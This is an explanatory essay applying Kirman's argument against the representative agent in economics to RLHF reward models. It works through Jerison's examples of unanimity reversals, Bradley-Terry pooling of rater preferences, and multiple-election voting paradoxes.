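# Can an AI system tuned to the average user be wrong for every user? Kirman's argument about the representative agent, applied to learned systems

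## Kirman's claim, and three ways one system can be wrong for everyone

A representative agent is a single imagined decision-maker whose choices stand for the combined choices of a group. The idea is used mainly in macroeconomics, the study of whole economies, where one "representative household" often stands in for millions of households that differ in income, age and taste. Francis Edgeworth wrote of a "representative particular" in 1881, and Alfred Marshall of a "representative firm" in 1890. In *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, the economist Alan Kirman (1992) argued that economists should abandon the idea. One of his reasons was that a representative agent can prefer one situation to another while every person it stands for prefers the opposite.

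Developers of AI assistants do something that looks similar. They collect judgements from many people, fit one scoring function to all those judgements, and train the assistant to produce responses that score well. If a representative consumer can be wrong about every consumer, perhaps an assistant tuned to the average user can be wrong for every user. Before anyone can test this, they need to separate at least three different failures that "wrong for everyone" covers, only one of which Kirman's argument concerns.

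### Why economists use a representative agent

Economists model an average household partly for convenience. To study how a rise in interest rates affects spending, they can solve one household's problem instead of millions. Economics Observatory's *How are economic models adapting to rising inequality and the pandemic* describes the average household as an assumption that makes models easier and is a reasonable starting point in some contexts.

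Economists also had a methodological reason to use a representative agent. In 1976 Robert Lucas pointed out that relationships estimated from past data can break down when policy changes, because people respond to the new policy. Economists concluded that their models should start from the decisions of individuals, an approach they call microfoundations. A model with one household does this in a limited sense, because it includes that household's decisions. *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents* (Jackson and Yariv, 2018) dates the representative agent's rise to standard practice from this "Lucas critique".

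Kirman's third reason concerns equilibrium, the state in which prices balance supply and demand. Economists would like an economy to have a single equilibrium and to return to it after a disturbance. Otherwise, comparing the economy before and after a policy has no clear meaning. A textbook consumer's demand has the properties that guarantee this, but the summed demand of many such consumers need not. In the 1970s Sonnenschein, Mantel and Debreu proved that summed demand is guaranteed to keep only three properties: it varies continuously with prices, total spending stays within the total budget, and only relative prices matter. A group of consistent shoppers can therefore choose x over y on one occasion and y over x on another, which no consistent shopper would do alone. Economists who assume that the group behaves as one shopper are assuming this problem away.

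The assumption is seldom true. Jackson and Yariv asked when a population has a representative of its own kind, meaning an agent whose utility from the average allocation equals the weighted average of everyone's utility from their own allocations. (Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one person.) They proved that when each person has a private allocation, such a representative exists only if utility rises in a straight line with consumption and at the same rate for everyone. Economists almost never use utility functions like that. For example, if each member of a group has a constant degree of risk aversion, but the degree differs between members, the group's combined risk aversion changes with the size of the reward, so the representative lacks the constant risk aversion that every member has.

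### Kirman's four objections

Kirman first objects that a group of people who each pursue their own interests consistently need not act like one consistent person. Second, he argues that a representative who matches the group today may react differently from the group to a policy change. Third, even if the match holds before and after the change, the representative may prefer situation a to situation b while every individual prefers b. Fourth, when such a model fails a test, it is unclear whether the fault lies in the theory of behaviour or in the assumption that the group behaves as one person.

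The objection about preferences matters most here because it applies even if the representative predicts the group's total purchases perfectly under both the old policy and the new one. Kirman regards it as illegitimate to then recommend whichever outcome the representative prefers, and says that examples of this are easy to find in macroeconomics. Economists fit the representative to the group's total purchases at given prices and incomes, which does not guarantee that it ranks whole situations the way the group's members do. Michael Jerison had already given a numerical example with two consumers in 1984. So accurate prediction of what a group will choose is poor evidence about what is good for the people in it.

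Kirman wrote that the representative agent "deserves a decent burial", though he expected it to survive for as long as economists thought in terms of isolated individuals in anonymous markets. İmrohoroğlu (2025) reports in *Heterogeneous Agent Models* that models with differing agents have become central to macroeconomics and often replace the older framework. The older framework can still give similar totals. In *Fiscal and Monetary Policy with Heterogeneous Agents*, Auclert, Rognlie and Straub (2025) report that newer models with unequal households give similar aggregate effects to the standard model for monetary policy and balanced-budget fiscal policy, but make deficit-financed policy much more expansionary. This partly supports using a single household for forecasting, but it doesn't answer Kirman's objection about preferences, because he granted the forecasts for the sake of argument.

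### The fallacy of composition

Later summaries often describe Kirman's argument as being about the "fallacy of composition", the mistake of inferring that what is true of the parts must be true of the whole. Kirman never uses the phrase. He comes closest early on, when he calls it naive to say that "if all individuals have certain properties then so must the aggregate".

Caballero's *A Fallacy of Composition*, published the same year (1992), did use the label against representative-agent reasoning. It imagines firms that hire one worker at a time but fire two at a time. In a large population of such firms with independent fortunes, this asymmetry disappears from the total, because each firm reaches the point of firing half as often as the point of hiring. In a given period, about 20 in every 100 firms hire one worker and about 10 in every 100 fire two, so job creation and job destruction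 are equal. Someone who watched a single firm might wrongly expect the national figures to show the same asymmetry.

The label itself is slippery. Finocchiaro (2014), in *Ubiquity, Ambiguity, And Metarationality*, found three meanings that writers tend to confuse:

- Reasoning from "each" to "all together": a bus uses more petrol than a car, so all buses use more petrol than all cars.
- Reasoning from parts to a whole: every part of a machine is light, so the machine is light.
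- Reasoning from members to a group: grazing cattle on the common benefits one farmer, so it benefits all the farmers if they all do it.

Kirman's first objection fits the label well enough, since the error he attacks is inferring that a group is consistent because its members are. His objection about preferences fits it badly. An economist who concludes from the representative's preference that the people are better off is reasoning from the aggregate to its members, which logicians call the fallacy of division. The story of the common is different again, because it contains no representative. Everyone in it judges their own situation correctly, and the harm comes from what they do together.

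### Three claims to keep apart

When someone says that a system built for the average person is bad for everyone, they may mean any of the following.

1. The aggregate ranks Y above X although every member prefers X to Y. This is a unanimity reversal. Example: a caterer works out from an office's past orders that the office would rather have fish than pasta, and every person in the office would rather have pasta.
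2. One default gives each person less than a tailored version would, though no other single default is better for all. Example: two people with size 40 and size 44 feet share a pair of size 42 boots.
3. Advice is good for each person who follows it alone but bad for all when all follow it. Example: one spectator who stands up gets a better view, but when the whole crowd stands nobody sees any better and everyone's legs ache.

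Claim 1 is Kirman's. Let uᵢ(X) be the utility of outcome X to person i, and r(X) the score that the aggregate gives it. A unanimity reversal occurs when uᵢ(X) > uᵢ(Y) for every person i and yet r(Y) > r(X). This is the most serious of the three failures, because replacing Y with X would make everyone better off. It also violates what economists call unanimity or the Pareto condition, which requires the aggregate to rank X above Y if every member prefers X to Y. This is about the weakest demand one can make of a collective ranking.

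A well-known story resembles claim 1 but has a different cause. In 1974 the management writer Jerry Harvey described a family of four who take a long, hot drive to dinner in Abilene, Texas, although all of them would rather have stayed home, because each believes the others want to go. They misreport their wishes, so better reporting would have prevented the trip. It would not help Kirman's consumers, who already choose exactly as they prefer. The disagreement with their preferences arises only when an economist builds one imaginary consumer to account for their combined choices.

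Claim 2 can hold even when the aggregate is correct. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) compares a response that gives every person a utility of 2 with one that gives half of them 3 and the other half 1. A rule that averages utilities ranks the two equally, while a rule that multiplies them ranks the first higher. If a third response is worth 1 to the first half and 3 to the second, personalisation (giving different users different behaviour) can give everybody 3. With one default for all, the response worth 2 is a defensible choice, and neither alternative is better for everyone, but each person gets one point less than with personalisation. Whether that loss is a fault depends on the drawbacks of tailoring and on whether there are reasons to give everyone the same answer. People who complain of bland AI systems usually have something like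 claim 2 in mind, but calling claim 2 a case of Kirman's paradox is an overstatement.

Claim 3 can hold only if one person's utility depends on what other people do. Given how the rest behave, each person does better by following the advice, but they all do worse when everyone follows it than when nobody does. Improving the advice one person at a time cannot help, because each person's advice was already right for them and the problem is a lack of coordination. Personalisation may not help either, if the tailored versions push people in the same direction.

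The three can occur together, and a single complaint about an AI system may mix them. But evidence for one is not evidence for another. A survey in which every user prefers a personalised assistant supports claim 2 but not claim 1. Establishing claim 1 requires a specific pair of outcomes that every user ranks one way and the aggregate ranks the other way.

### How an AI system acquires a representative

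A language model trained only to continue text can produce many responses to the same prompt, some helpful and some not. Developers commonly steer it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which in its standard form has three steps.

First, raters read a prompt and two candidate responses and pick the better one. A rater is anyone whose judgements go into training, and need not be a user of the finished system. Second, developers put the raters' choices into one dataset and use it to fit a reward model, which is a learned function that gives every response a single score. Third, they train the AI to produce responses with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with.

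The second step usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of responses A and B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A score gap of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Only gaps matter, so adding 10 to every score would not change the probabilities. To fit the scores, developers adjust them until the predicted win rates come as close as possible to those in the data, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains. If raters choose A over B in 73 comparisons out of 100, and nothing else constrains the scores, the fitted gap is about 1.

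Those win rates are pooled, which creates the representative. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) defines the pooled win probability as the average, over all raters, of the probability that each prefers A to B. A pooled figure of 73% can arise because every rater finds A slightly better and picks it about three times in four, or because 73 raters in 100 always pick A while the other 27 always pick B. The reward model gets the same gap of 1 from both populations, although in the second the majority's answer is always wrong for the minority.

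The three responses from the example under claim 2 are a worse case still. Raters split evenly on every pair, so all the pooled win rates are 50% and the fitted scores are equal. A developer could not tell from the pooled ratings that each rater has a favourite, or that tailoring would make everyone better off.

The usual reading of RLHF does not treat this as a problem, because it assumes that raters are interchangeable and that their disagreements are noise around one shared truth. Halpern and colleagues note that the approach has worked well on tasks where raters largely agree. When raters' values differ, fitting the reward model means aggregating those values, a point that *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) also makes. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the AI directly from the comparisons without a separate reward model, still assumes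 that one reward function captures the interests of the whole population, according to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025).

A reward model can also misjudge users because its raters were different people. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) considers a reward model trained on pooled labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors, and concludes that the resulting AI optimises an implicit aggregation rule rather than society's preferences. The mismatch between raters and users is an ordinary sampling error, and it would remain even if the method of aggregation were faultless.

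The reward model therefore plays the role of Kirman's representative agent, since it is a single set of preferences fitted to the combined choices of many people. Under some conditions it can even contradict a preference that all the raters share, which would be claim 1 in full. But the macroeconomists Kirman criticizes use the representative agent to evaluate a policy, and someone can still ignore the result, whereas in RLHF the reward model's scores directly shape what the AI does.

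The last step can also magnify small differences. In the idealised case that Halpern and colleagues describe, training multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(βr), where r is the response's score and β sets how strongly training favours higher scores, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If two responses start out equally likely and their scores differ by 1, then with β = 1 the trained AI gives the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, which matches the share of raters who chose it. With β = 5, it gives that response more than 99% of the time, so the 27% of raters who wanted the other one will almost never see it.

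## The economic proof and the size of the disagreement

Kirman makes his point about preferences with a diagram of two people and two goods. The two people have equal incomes, so they face the same budget as each other in each situation. In the first situation, each person picks a basket of goods. Prices then change, and each person picks again. Kirman adds an imagined shopper who has the group's whole income and would buy exactly what the two people buy together in each situation. This shopper prefers the first situation, even though both people prefer the second.

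Invented numbers that fit the diagram make it easier to see how this can happen. Suppose Ann and Ben each have £20 and buy only bread and fuel.

| | Situation 1: loaf £1, fuel £2 | Situation 2: loaf £2, fuel £1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann buys | 10 loaves, 5 fuel | 5 loaves, 10 fuel |
| Ben buys | 8 loaves, 6 fuel | 4 loaves, 12 fuel |
| Total | 18 loaves, 11 fuel | 9 loaves, 22 fuel |

Neither person can afford in one situation what they buy in the other. Ann's first basket would cost her £25 at the second set of prices, and her second basket would cost £25 at the first, so her purchases don't show which situation she prefers. Suppose she and Ben both care most about keeping warm and prefer situation 2. The group's total purchases don't show this either, because the first total would cost £47 in situation 2 and the second would cost £53 in situation 1, and the group only ever has £40. An economist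 can therefore invent a single shopper who buys the group's total in each situation but cares more about bread, and so prefers situation 1. A model based on this shopper would predict the group's purchases perfectly in both situations but would be wrong about which situation is better for Ann and Ben.

Michael Jerison, who wrote the 1984 example, notes in *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers* (1997) that Kirman's shopper matches the group only at the two budgets in the diagram. This arguably gives the economist too much freedom in choosing the shopper's preferences. Jerison sets a stricter standard, under which the representative must buy what the group buys at every combination of prices and total income. A complete record of what a shopper would buy at every budget determines the shopper's preferences, so the economist can no longer choose them, but the reversal can still occur.

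### A doubled price

In Jerison's example A, two people have equal incomes. Suppose each income is 1, each of two goods costs 1, and the price of good 1 then doubles. How much income would each person need to be as well off as before?

Jerison starts with two people who need the same income for different reasons. The first has Cobb-Douglas preferences, which means they spend a fixed share of their income on each good whatever the prices, in this case about 81% on good 1. This person can replace some of good 1 with good 2 when good 1 gets more expensive, and needs an income of 2^0.807, or 1.75. The second person always uses three units of good 1 with one unit of good 2 and can't replace one with the other. They start with 0.75 of good 1 and 0.25 of good 2, which costs 1.5 + 0.25 = 1.75 at the new prices. At this stage, a representative of these two people also needs 1.75.

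Jerison then changes what both people buy when they are worse off than at the start, so that they buy much less of good 1 and spend the money on good 2. Their purchases are otherwise unchanged. Both people still need 75% more income after the price rise, because an income of 1.75 leaves them exactly as well off as at the start.

The representative's answer changes a great deal. Jerison checked numerically that the new pair still has a representative in his strict sense, and calculated that this representative needs only about 12% more income to make up for the doubled price. The people need 75% more, so the total income they need is about 56% higher than the representative's (1.75/1.12 ≈ 1.56).

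Suppose the price doubles and average income rises to 1.5. The representative needs only 1.12 to be as well off as before, so it ranks the new situation above the old one. Each person needs 1.75 and is 0.25 short, so both are worse off. This is a unanimity reversal, even though the representative would have predicted the pair's total purchases correctly at every price between the old one and the new one.

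### Where the 12% comes from

When the price of a good rises by a penny, a shopper who buys ten units needs about ten pence to stay as well off as before. Compensation for a large price rise is the sum of many such small payments, each based on what the shopper would buy at that price if kept exactly as well off as at the start. Jerison's change applies only when a person is worse off than at the start, so it doesn't affect that person's own compensation.

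The representative's sum uses the two people's average purchases at whatever average income the payments have reached so far. The two people need the same income when the price is 1 and again when it is 2, but not in between. At a price of 1.5, the first person needs about 1.387 and the second needs 1.375. An income between those figures leaves the first person slightly worse off than at the start, so that person cuts back on good 1. Average purchases fall, which makes the next payment smaller. Average income is soon too low for the second person, who also cuts back. Once the pair buys almost none of good 1, further increases in its price add almost no compensation, and the total stalls at about 12%. The fall in purchases is counted as if the price of good 1 hardly mattered, but the two people cut back because they had become worse off.

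The example requires the two people's needs to match at both ends of the price rise and differ in the middle. Jerison had shown in 1984 that if the situations that leave everyone exactly as well off as before form one unbroken path, the representative must be indifferent between all of them. Here the path is broken because one person can substitute between the goods and the other can't.

### What the group's choices can prove

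Jerison also proves that one kind of preference held by the representative can't be wrong for every member of the group. Economists say that a shopper directly reveals a preference for situation S over situation T if, in S, the shopper could have bought the basket from T and had money left over. Jerison's Lemma 1 states that if the representative directly reveals a preference for S over T, then at least one member of the group is better off in S.

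The proof takes a few lines. Let mᵢ be person i's income in S, and let cᵢ be the cost, at the prices in S, of the basket that person i buys in T. The representative buys the sum of everyone's baskets with the sum of everyone's incomes, so its revealed preference means that

c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ < m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ.

If every cᵢ were at least as large as mᵢ, the left side could not be smaller than the right. So at least one person has cᵢ < mᵢ. That person could have afforded their T basket in S with money left over, so they are better off in S.

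In the example of the doubled price, the average starting basket contains about 0.78 of good 1 and 0.22 of good 2, and costs about 1.78 after the price rise. The pair's average income is 1.5, so they can't afford it and the lemma doesn't apply. The representative's preference for the new situation comes from a series of many small comparisons at the prices in between. In each comparison, at least one of the two people agrees with the representative, but it isn't always the same person, and by the last comparison both are worse off.

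The lemma also limits how far the representative's answer can be from the people's. Suppose the representative always spends half its income on each good, and both prices and its income start at 1. If the price of good 1 doubles, the representative needs an income of √2, about 1.414, to be as well off as before. Its old basket, half a unit of each good, now costs 1.5, so by the lemma any income above 1.5 makes somebody better off. Its new basket would cost three quarters of its new income at the old prices. If the new income is below 1.333, that is less than the original income of 1, so by the lemma somebody was better off before the price rise. An income that exactly compensates everyone must therefore lie between 1.333 and 1.5, within about 6% of the representative's 1.414. An even split between the goods is the worst case, so the 6% limit holds for every Cobb-Douglas representative when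 one of two prices doubles.

### How large the gap is likely to be

The first known reversals were either small or fragile. In Jerison's 1984 example, a payment of less than 0.5% of the group's total income would bring the representative back into agreement with the people. Dow and Werlang (1988), in *The consistency of welfare judgments with a representative consumer*, also showed that the representative's utility can rise when every actual consumer is worse off. Their gap is larger, but according to Jerison it requires a sudden jump in how people's incomes respond to prices and total income. The doubled-price example was meant to settle whether a gap could be large and also persist under small changes in people's preferences. According to Jerison's 2006 version of *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers*, it can, but only if the representative has a Giffen good.

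A Giffen good is one that people buy more of when its price rises. The standard example is a staple food. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, drawing on work by Jensen and Miller, describe households that worry about getting enough to eat and whose diet consists of one staple and one fancier food. The staple is their cheapest source of calories, takes up much of their budget and has no ready substitute. When its price rises, they can no longer afford as much of the fancier food, so they eat more of the staple to make up the calories. This happens only if the households are poor, but not so poor that they already eat only the staple.

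Good 2 serves as the staple in Jerison's example. If its price rises, both people become worse off and switch from good 1 to good 2. A large gap requires the representative to do this too, so the group's total purchases of some good must rise because its price has risen. This is a much stronger requirement than a few poor households behaving this way. For the price changes that economists usually study, Jerison rules out large gaps when everyone has a fixed share of total income and buys more of every good as their income rises.

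Most representative consumers in macroeconomics are also homothetic, meaning that when their income doubles they buy twice as much of everything. Jerison shows that this keeps the gap small even when some people buy less of a good as they become richer. In 1987, Robert Lucas calculated that a representative consumer would give up 42% of its initial consumption for growth of 6% a year instead of 3%. The figure seemed surprisingly high, and one possible explanation was that the representative's preferences differed from those of the people it stood for. Jerison tested this calculation.

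To check, Jerison built two pairs of consumers whose tastes for early and late consumption differed sharply. In the first pair, an increase in the interest rate from 9.37% to 15.8% raised the representative's growth rate from 3% to 6%, and the people needed about 2.2% more wealth than the representative to make up for the change in prices. In the second pair, with a Cobb-Douglas representative, the largest gap was just under 3.4%. The lemma alone allows gaps of 9.6% and 11.8%, but Jerison considers his examples close to the worst possible for price changes of this size, so Lucas's 42% must have some other explanation.

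These results make the reversal look like a minor problem for most macroeconomic models. They are less informative about groups whose total purchases don't follow the usual patterns. Jerison also notes that for any smooth set of preferences, there can be a group whose representative has those preferences but whose members would all contradict it, so nobody can rule out a reversal by inspecting the representative alone.

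### When a reversal cannot happen

Economists call a representative "positive" if it matches the group's purchases, and "normative" if its preferences are also a sound guide to the group's welfare. The best-known guarantee of a normative representative comes from W. M. Gorman's work in the 1950s. As Cherchye, Crawford and colleagues (2015) explain it, if you plot each person's purchases of a good against their income, the lines must all be straight and have the same slope. This means rich and poor must spend an extra pound in the same way, so moving money from one person to another leaves the group's total purchases unchanged.

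This condition rules out a reversal because it lets us write each person's utility as

vᵢ = aᵢ(p) + b(p) × mᵢ,

where p stands for prices and mᵢ for the person's income. The first term can differ between people, but the value of an extra pound, b(p), is the same for everyone. Adding up these utilities gives an expression that depends only on prices and total income, and this sum serves as the representative's utility. If everyone is better off, the sum is higher, so the representative must agree. The price of this guarantee is an assumption that is plainly false for most goods, since people on low and high incomes don't spend an extra pound alike.

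A second guarantee allows people to spend differently but requires someone to manage their incomes. Suppose a planner has a social welfare function, a rule that scores each situation by how well off everyone is and gives a higher score when everyone is better off. Whenever prices change, the planner redistributes income to get the highest possible score. Jerison (2023), in *Social welfare and the unrepresentative representative consumer*, explains that the group's total purchases then match those of a representative with the planner's preferences. This representative can't oppose a change that benefits everybody, because the planner wouldn't. But Jerison also proves that a group can have a representative even if its distribution of income is not the best one under any social welfare function. A reversal is then possible, though not inevitable, since his 1997 paper includes a pair of consumers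 with a badly distributed income and a representative that never contradicts them both.

Dow and Werlang showed that a representative agent never reverses a unanimous preference if and only if its preferences match some social welfare function. The "if" direction is immediate, since a social welfare function always gives a higher score when everyone is better off.

For the other half, suppose that the representative never reverses a unanimous preference, and take two situations, A and B, between which every member is indifferent. The representative must be indifferent too. If it preferred A, we could take a tiny amount of income from everyone in A. Every member would then prefer B while the representative still preferred A, which would reverse a unanimous preference. So the representative's ranking depends only on how well off each member is and rises when they all become better off, which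 makes it a social welfare function.

Even so, the function may not be a good one. Jerison points out that the representative's preferences give more weight to richer people, because they consume more. Even a representative that never contradicts the whole group may recommend policies that favour its richest members. A planner who cared more about the poor would disagree with it, and neither would be making a logical mistake.

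*Beyond the Mean* (2024) points out that economists can't tell a normative representative from a merely positive one by average purchases alone, and proposes a test that also uses the spread of purchases among people who have the same income and face the same prices. If everyone shops consistently and a positive representative exists, that representative tracks average welfare only if this spread stays the same as income rises. This standard is stricter than the absence of reversals, because the representative must get the size of gains and losses right as well as their direction.

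Jerison cites studies of household spending in France, Britain and the United States which suggest that the spread usually grows with income. In his earlier article, *Optimal income distribution rules and representative consumers* (1994), he showed that when people have fixed shares of total income, a growing spread is necessary for those shares to be optimal under some social welfare function. The evidence is therefore encouraging for anyone who uses a representative consumer, but Jerison left open whether a growing spread is enough to rule out reversals.

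In some settings, economists can derive a normative representative consumer without assuming that people are very similar. In *Discrete-Choice Models and Representative Consumer Theory*, Dubé, Joo and Kim study a broad class of models in which people choose between perfect substitutes and each option's utility includes a random personal component. They prove that the representative consumer in these models is always normative. The result depends on the structure of those models, so it doesn't extend to shoppers in general.

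Jackson and Yariv's much more negative result, that a representative of the group's own kind requires straight-line utility, comes from a stricter demand. The reason is easiest to see with smooth utility functions. If one person gets a little more of a good, the representative's utility from the average must change by the same amount as the weighted average of everyone's utilities, so the value of a little more to that person must equal its value to the representative at the average. If somebody else's allocation then changes while the first person's stays fixed, the average moves, but the value of a little more to the first person doesn't change, so its value to the representative can't change either. The representative must therefore value an extra unit equally at every level of consumption, and so must each person.

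They also study goods that everyone shares, such as a park. A representative can exist there without straight-line utility, but only if the feature on which people differ, such as patience or tolerance of risk, enters their utility separately from the good. The usual models of patience and risk fail this condition too. The result does not show that reversals are common, because a representative can misstate the group's average welfare and still agree with the group whenever it is unanimous.

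### Burial or restricted use

Jerison thinks that abandoning the representative agent, as Kirman urged, just because a reversal is possible "would be going too far." A reversal may be tiny or arise only in unrealistic settings, and he thinks whether a representative is good enough depends on the policies and the group under study.

Jerison is more convincing than Kirman on the size of reversals, at least for standard macroeconomic models. But Kirman has other arguments against the representative agent, and Jerison concedes many of them. Jerison's calculations assume a representative whose purchases match the group's at every budget, but he says no such representative exists in a typical economy with more than two goods, because small changes in people's preferences are enough to rule one out. He adds that his reassuring results don't extend the use of these models very far. Making people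 more alike doesn't solve this problem either. Kirman says he and K. Koch proved that even when people have identical preferences and almost identical incomes, their combined demand can be almost as badly behaved as anyone likes.

An economist can sometimes still fit a single household to an economy's totals, but that household may have strange tastes. *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?* (An, Chang and Kim, 2008) models an economy of differing people who cannot fully insure themselves or freely adjust their hours of work. A single household could reproduce that economy's totals only if its tastes shifted over time or broke the usual assumption that each extra unit is worth less than the last. Using such a household to judge anyone's welfare would be hard to defend.

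Models with differing households now often replace the representative agent. Auclert (2025), in *HANK*, singles out heterogeneous-agent New Keynesian (HANK) models as a natural candidate for the new core of practical macroeconomics. One reason is that they match how people spend unexpected money. *Understanding the Macroeconomic Implications of Heterogeneity* (Auclert, Rognlie and Straub, 2026) reports that Norwegian lottery winners spend about half of their winnings in the first year and continue to spend more than usual for several years. A representative household spreads the money over its lifetime and spends only about 5% in the first year. Several leading central banks are building models on Auclert, Rognlie and Straub's framework. HANK models also let economists calculate different households' gains and losses directly, without relying on a representative's preferences.

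The older representative-agent models still forecast some things well. In *Estimating HANK for Central Banks*, Acharya, Chen and colleagues compared a standard one with a prominent model in which households differ, using data that neither had been fitted to. The representative-agent model forecast real economic activity notably better. The other model's consumption forecasts were especially disappointing, because the treatment of households is where the two kinds of model mainly differ.

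## Which kinds of averaging can overrule a unanimous group

In Jerison's example, both consumers lose from a change that the representative consumer prefers, because the economist treats their summed purchases as one person's. A developer might instead average how much users value each outcome, the settings they choose, their votes on each feature, or their beliefs about what will happen. Averaging the values can never overrule a group that agrees, but the other methods can, even with only two or three people.

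### Averaging utilities

Suppose every member of a group prefers X to Y, so that uᵢ(X) > uᵢ(Y) for every person i. Give each person a positive weight wᵢ and add up the results:

w₁u₁(X) + … + wₙuₙ(X) > w₁u₁(Y) + … + wₙuₙ(Y).

Every term on the left is larger than the matching term on the right, so the left side is larger. This holds even if the weights are unfair. An average that puts 99% of the weight on one person gives everyone else little influence, but it still can't contradict a preference everyone shares.

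In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a converse, that under certain assumptions society's utility must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, give or take a constant. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) set out the assumptions in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*. Each person, and society as a whole, ranks gambles by expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Everyone agrees on the probabilities. If every person is indifferent between two gambles, society is too.

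The proof describes each gamble by a list of everyone's expected utilities. If two gambles have the same list, everyone is indifferent between them, so society must value them equally. Society's valuation can therefore depend only on the list. If a fair coin decides between two gambles, the list for the combined gamble is halfway between their lists. Society's valuation is also halfway between its valuations of the two, because society uses expected utility. With a biased coin, the list and the valuation both move the same fraction of the way from one gamble to the other. Only a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant, behaves like this.

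The assumption about indifference doesn't guarantee positive weights. A society that valued every outcome at minus the sum of everyone's utilities would satisfy the assumption and still reverse every unanimous preference. Harsanyi needed a further condition to exclude this, such as requiring society to prefer whatever everyone prefers.

The theorem rules out some methods that look reasonable, such as multiplying people's utilities. Suppose one response gives each of two users a utility of 2, for a product of 4. A second response gives them 3.1 and 1.1, and a third gives them 1.1 and 3.1, each for a product of 3.41. Tossing a coin between the two unequal responses gives each user an expected utility of 2.1, so both prefer the coin toss to the equal response. But the coin toss has an expected product of only 3.41, so a society that maximizes the expected product chooses the equal response.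 Someone who values equal outcomes may accept this, even though it overrules both users.

### Averaging settings

Developers can't observe utilities directly, so they may ask people for something simpler, such as their favourite setting. Suppose an assistant has two users and a length setting that runs from 0 for one-line answers to 10 for essays. One user's ideal is 0 and the other's is 10. Each user gets a utility of 1 from any setting within 2 points of their ideal and 0 from any other.

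The average of the two ideals is 5, which is useless to both users. Choosing between 0 and 10 by coin toss gives each an expected utility of 0.5, so both prefer it to 5. Alternating between short and long answers would also be better for both than always using 5.

Averaging settings gives the same answer as averaging utilities if each user's loss grows with the square of the distance from their ideal. For a setting x, the average loss of the two users would then be

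½[x² + (x − 10)²] = (x − 5)² + 25,

which is smallest at 5. Someone who averages settings is therefore acting as if users had utilities of this shape. The real users in the example don't. They lose everything once the setting is more than 2 points from their ideal, and going further makes no difference to them. If each extra point of distance hurt at least as much as the one before, neither user would prefer the coin toss to a setting of 5.

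No fixed setting in this example is better than 5 for both users, so the coin toss is the only alternative they both prefer. If people dislike the middle of the scale, they can also agree on a fixed alternative. Suppose one person likes iced tea best and another likes hot tea best, but both would accept either rather than drink it lukewarm. The average of their favourite temperatures is the worst choice for both. People can't all prefer another fixed setting to the average if everyone's utility falls steadily as the setting moves away from their ideal in either direction. Raising the setting above the average then hurts the person with the lowest ideal, and lowering it hurts the person with the highest.

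### Voting on one feature at a time

Suppose an assistant has three optional features, and three users vote on whether to switch each one on by default.

| | Web search | Worked examples | Quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | On | On | Off |
| User 2 | On | Off | On |
| User 3 | Off | On | On |
| Majority | On, 2 to 1 | On, 2 to 1 | On, 2 to 1 |

Each feature makes answers longer. Everyone wants exactly two features and considers having all three the worst combination because the answers become unreadable, but the majority vote switches on all three.

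The same problem arises in referendums and in elections for several offices at once. Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998) show in *The paradox of multiple elections* that the winning combination can be the one that the fewest people voted for. One of their examples has the same pattern of votes as the table, with three offices in place of three features. They also found a real case in Los Angeles County in 1990, when 1.8 million people voted on 28 propositions. They warn, however, that the paradox concerns only first choices, so a combination that nobody voted for could still be everyone's second choice.

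The table's outcome is worse than that because everyone ranks it last. Lacy and Niou (2000), in *A Problem with Referendums*, show that majority voting can choose an outcome that every voter ranks last. This requires at least some voters to have non-separable preferences, where what they want on one issue depends on what happens on the others. For example, User 1 wants worked examples if quotations are off, but not if web search and quotations are both on.

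Xia, Lang and Ying write in *Sequential voting rules and multiple elections paradoxes* that separable preferences are a tiny proportion of all possible preferences. With three yes-or-no issues, only 96 of the 40,320 possible rankings of the combinations are separable. Real preferences aren't drawn at random from those rankings, so the proportion of them that are separable could be much higher, but developers have little reason to assume that features never interact.

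### Why independent features don't solve the problem

Voting on each issue separately can produce an outcome that everyone likes less than another, even when nobody's preferences on one issue depend on the others. Benoît and Kornhauser (2009), in *Only a Dictatorship is Efficient or Neutral*, give an example in which three voters elect a sheriff, a judge and a fire chief, choosing between an A candidate and a B candidate for each post. Each voter prefers B for one post and A for the other two. The first prefers B for sheriff, the second for judge and the third for fire chief, so the A candidates win every post by 2 to 1.

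Suppose each voter cares most about the post for which they prefer B. They get a utility of 3 if the B candidate wins that post and 1 for each of their other favourites who wins. The three A candidates give every voter 1 + 1 = 2, while the three B candidates would give every voter 3, so all three voters would prefer the B candidates, who lost every contest. Adding up utilities for each post would have elected the B candidates, because one voter's 3 outweighs the other two voters' combined 2.

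Majority voting misses this because it records which candidate each voter prefers but not how much they care. Brams and colleagues show that voting office by office is equivalent to a scoring system in which each voter gives a combination one point for every office where it matches their vote and subtracts one for every office where it doesn't. In the feature example, having all three features on matches each user on two features and differs on one, so it gets one point from each user, for a total of 3. User 1's favourite combination gets 3 from User 1 but −1 from each of the others, for a total of 1. The vote therefore adds up a kind of utility, but one that comes from the scoring system rather than from the users. The scores treat a third feature as a small departure from what each user wants, when the users consider having all three the worst possible result.

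Replacing majority voting with another rule doesn't help much. Benoît and Kornhauser prove that with three or more posts, every method that decides each post separately, except dictatorship, can produce an outcome that everyone likes less than some alternative. Dictatorship avoids this only because the dictator always gets their favourite outcome.

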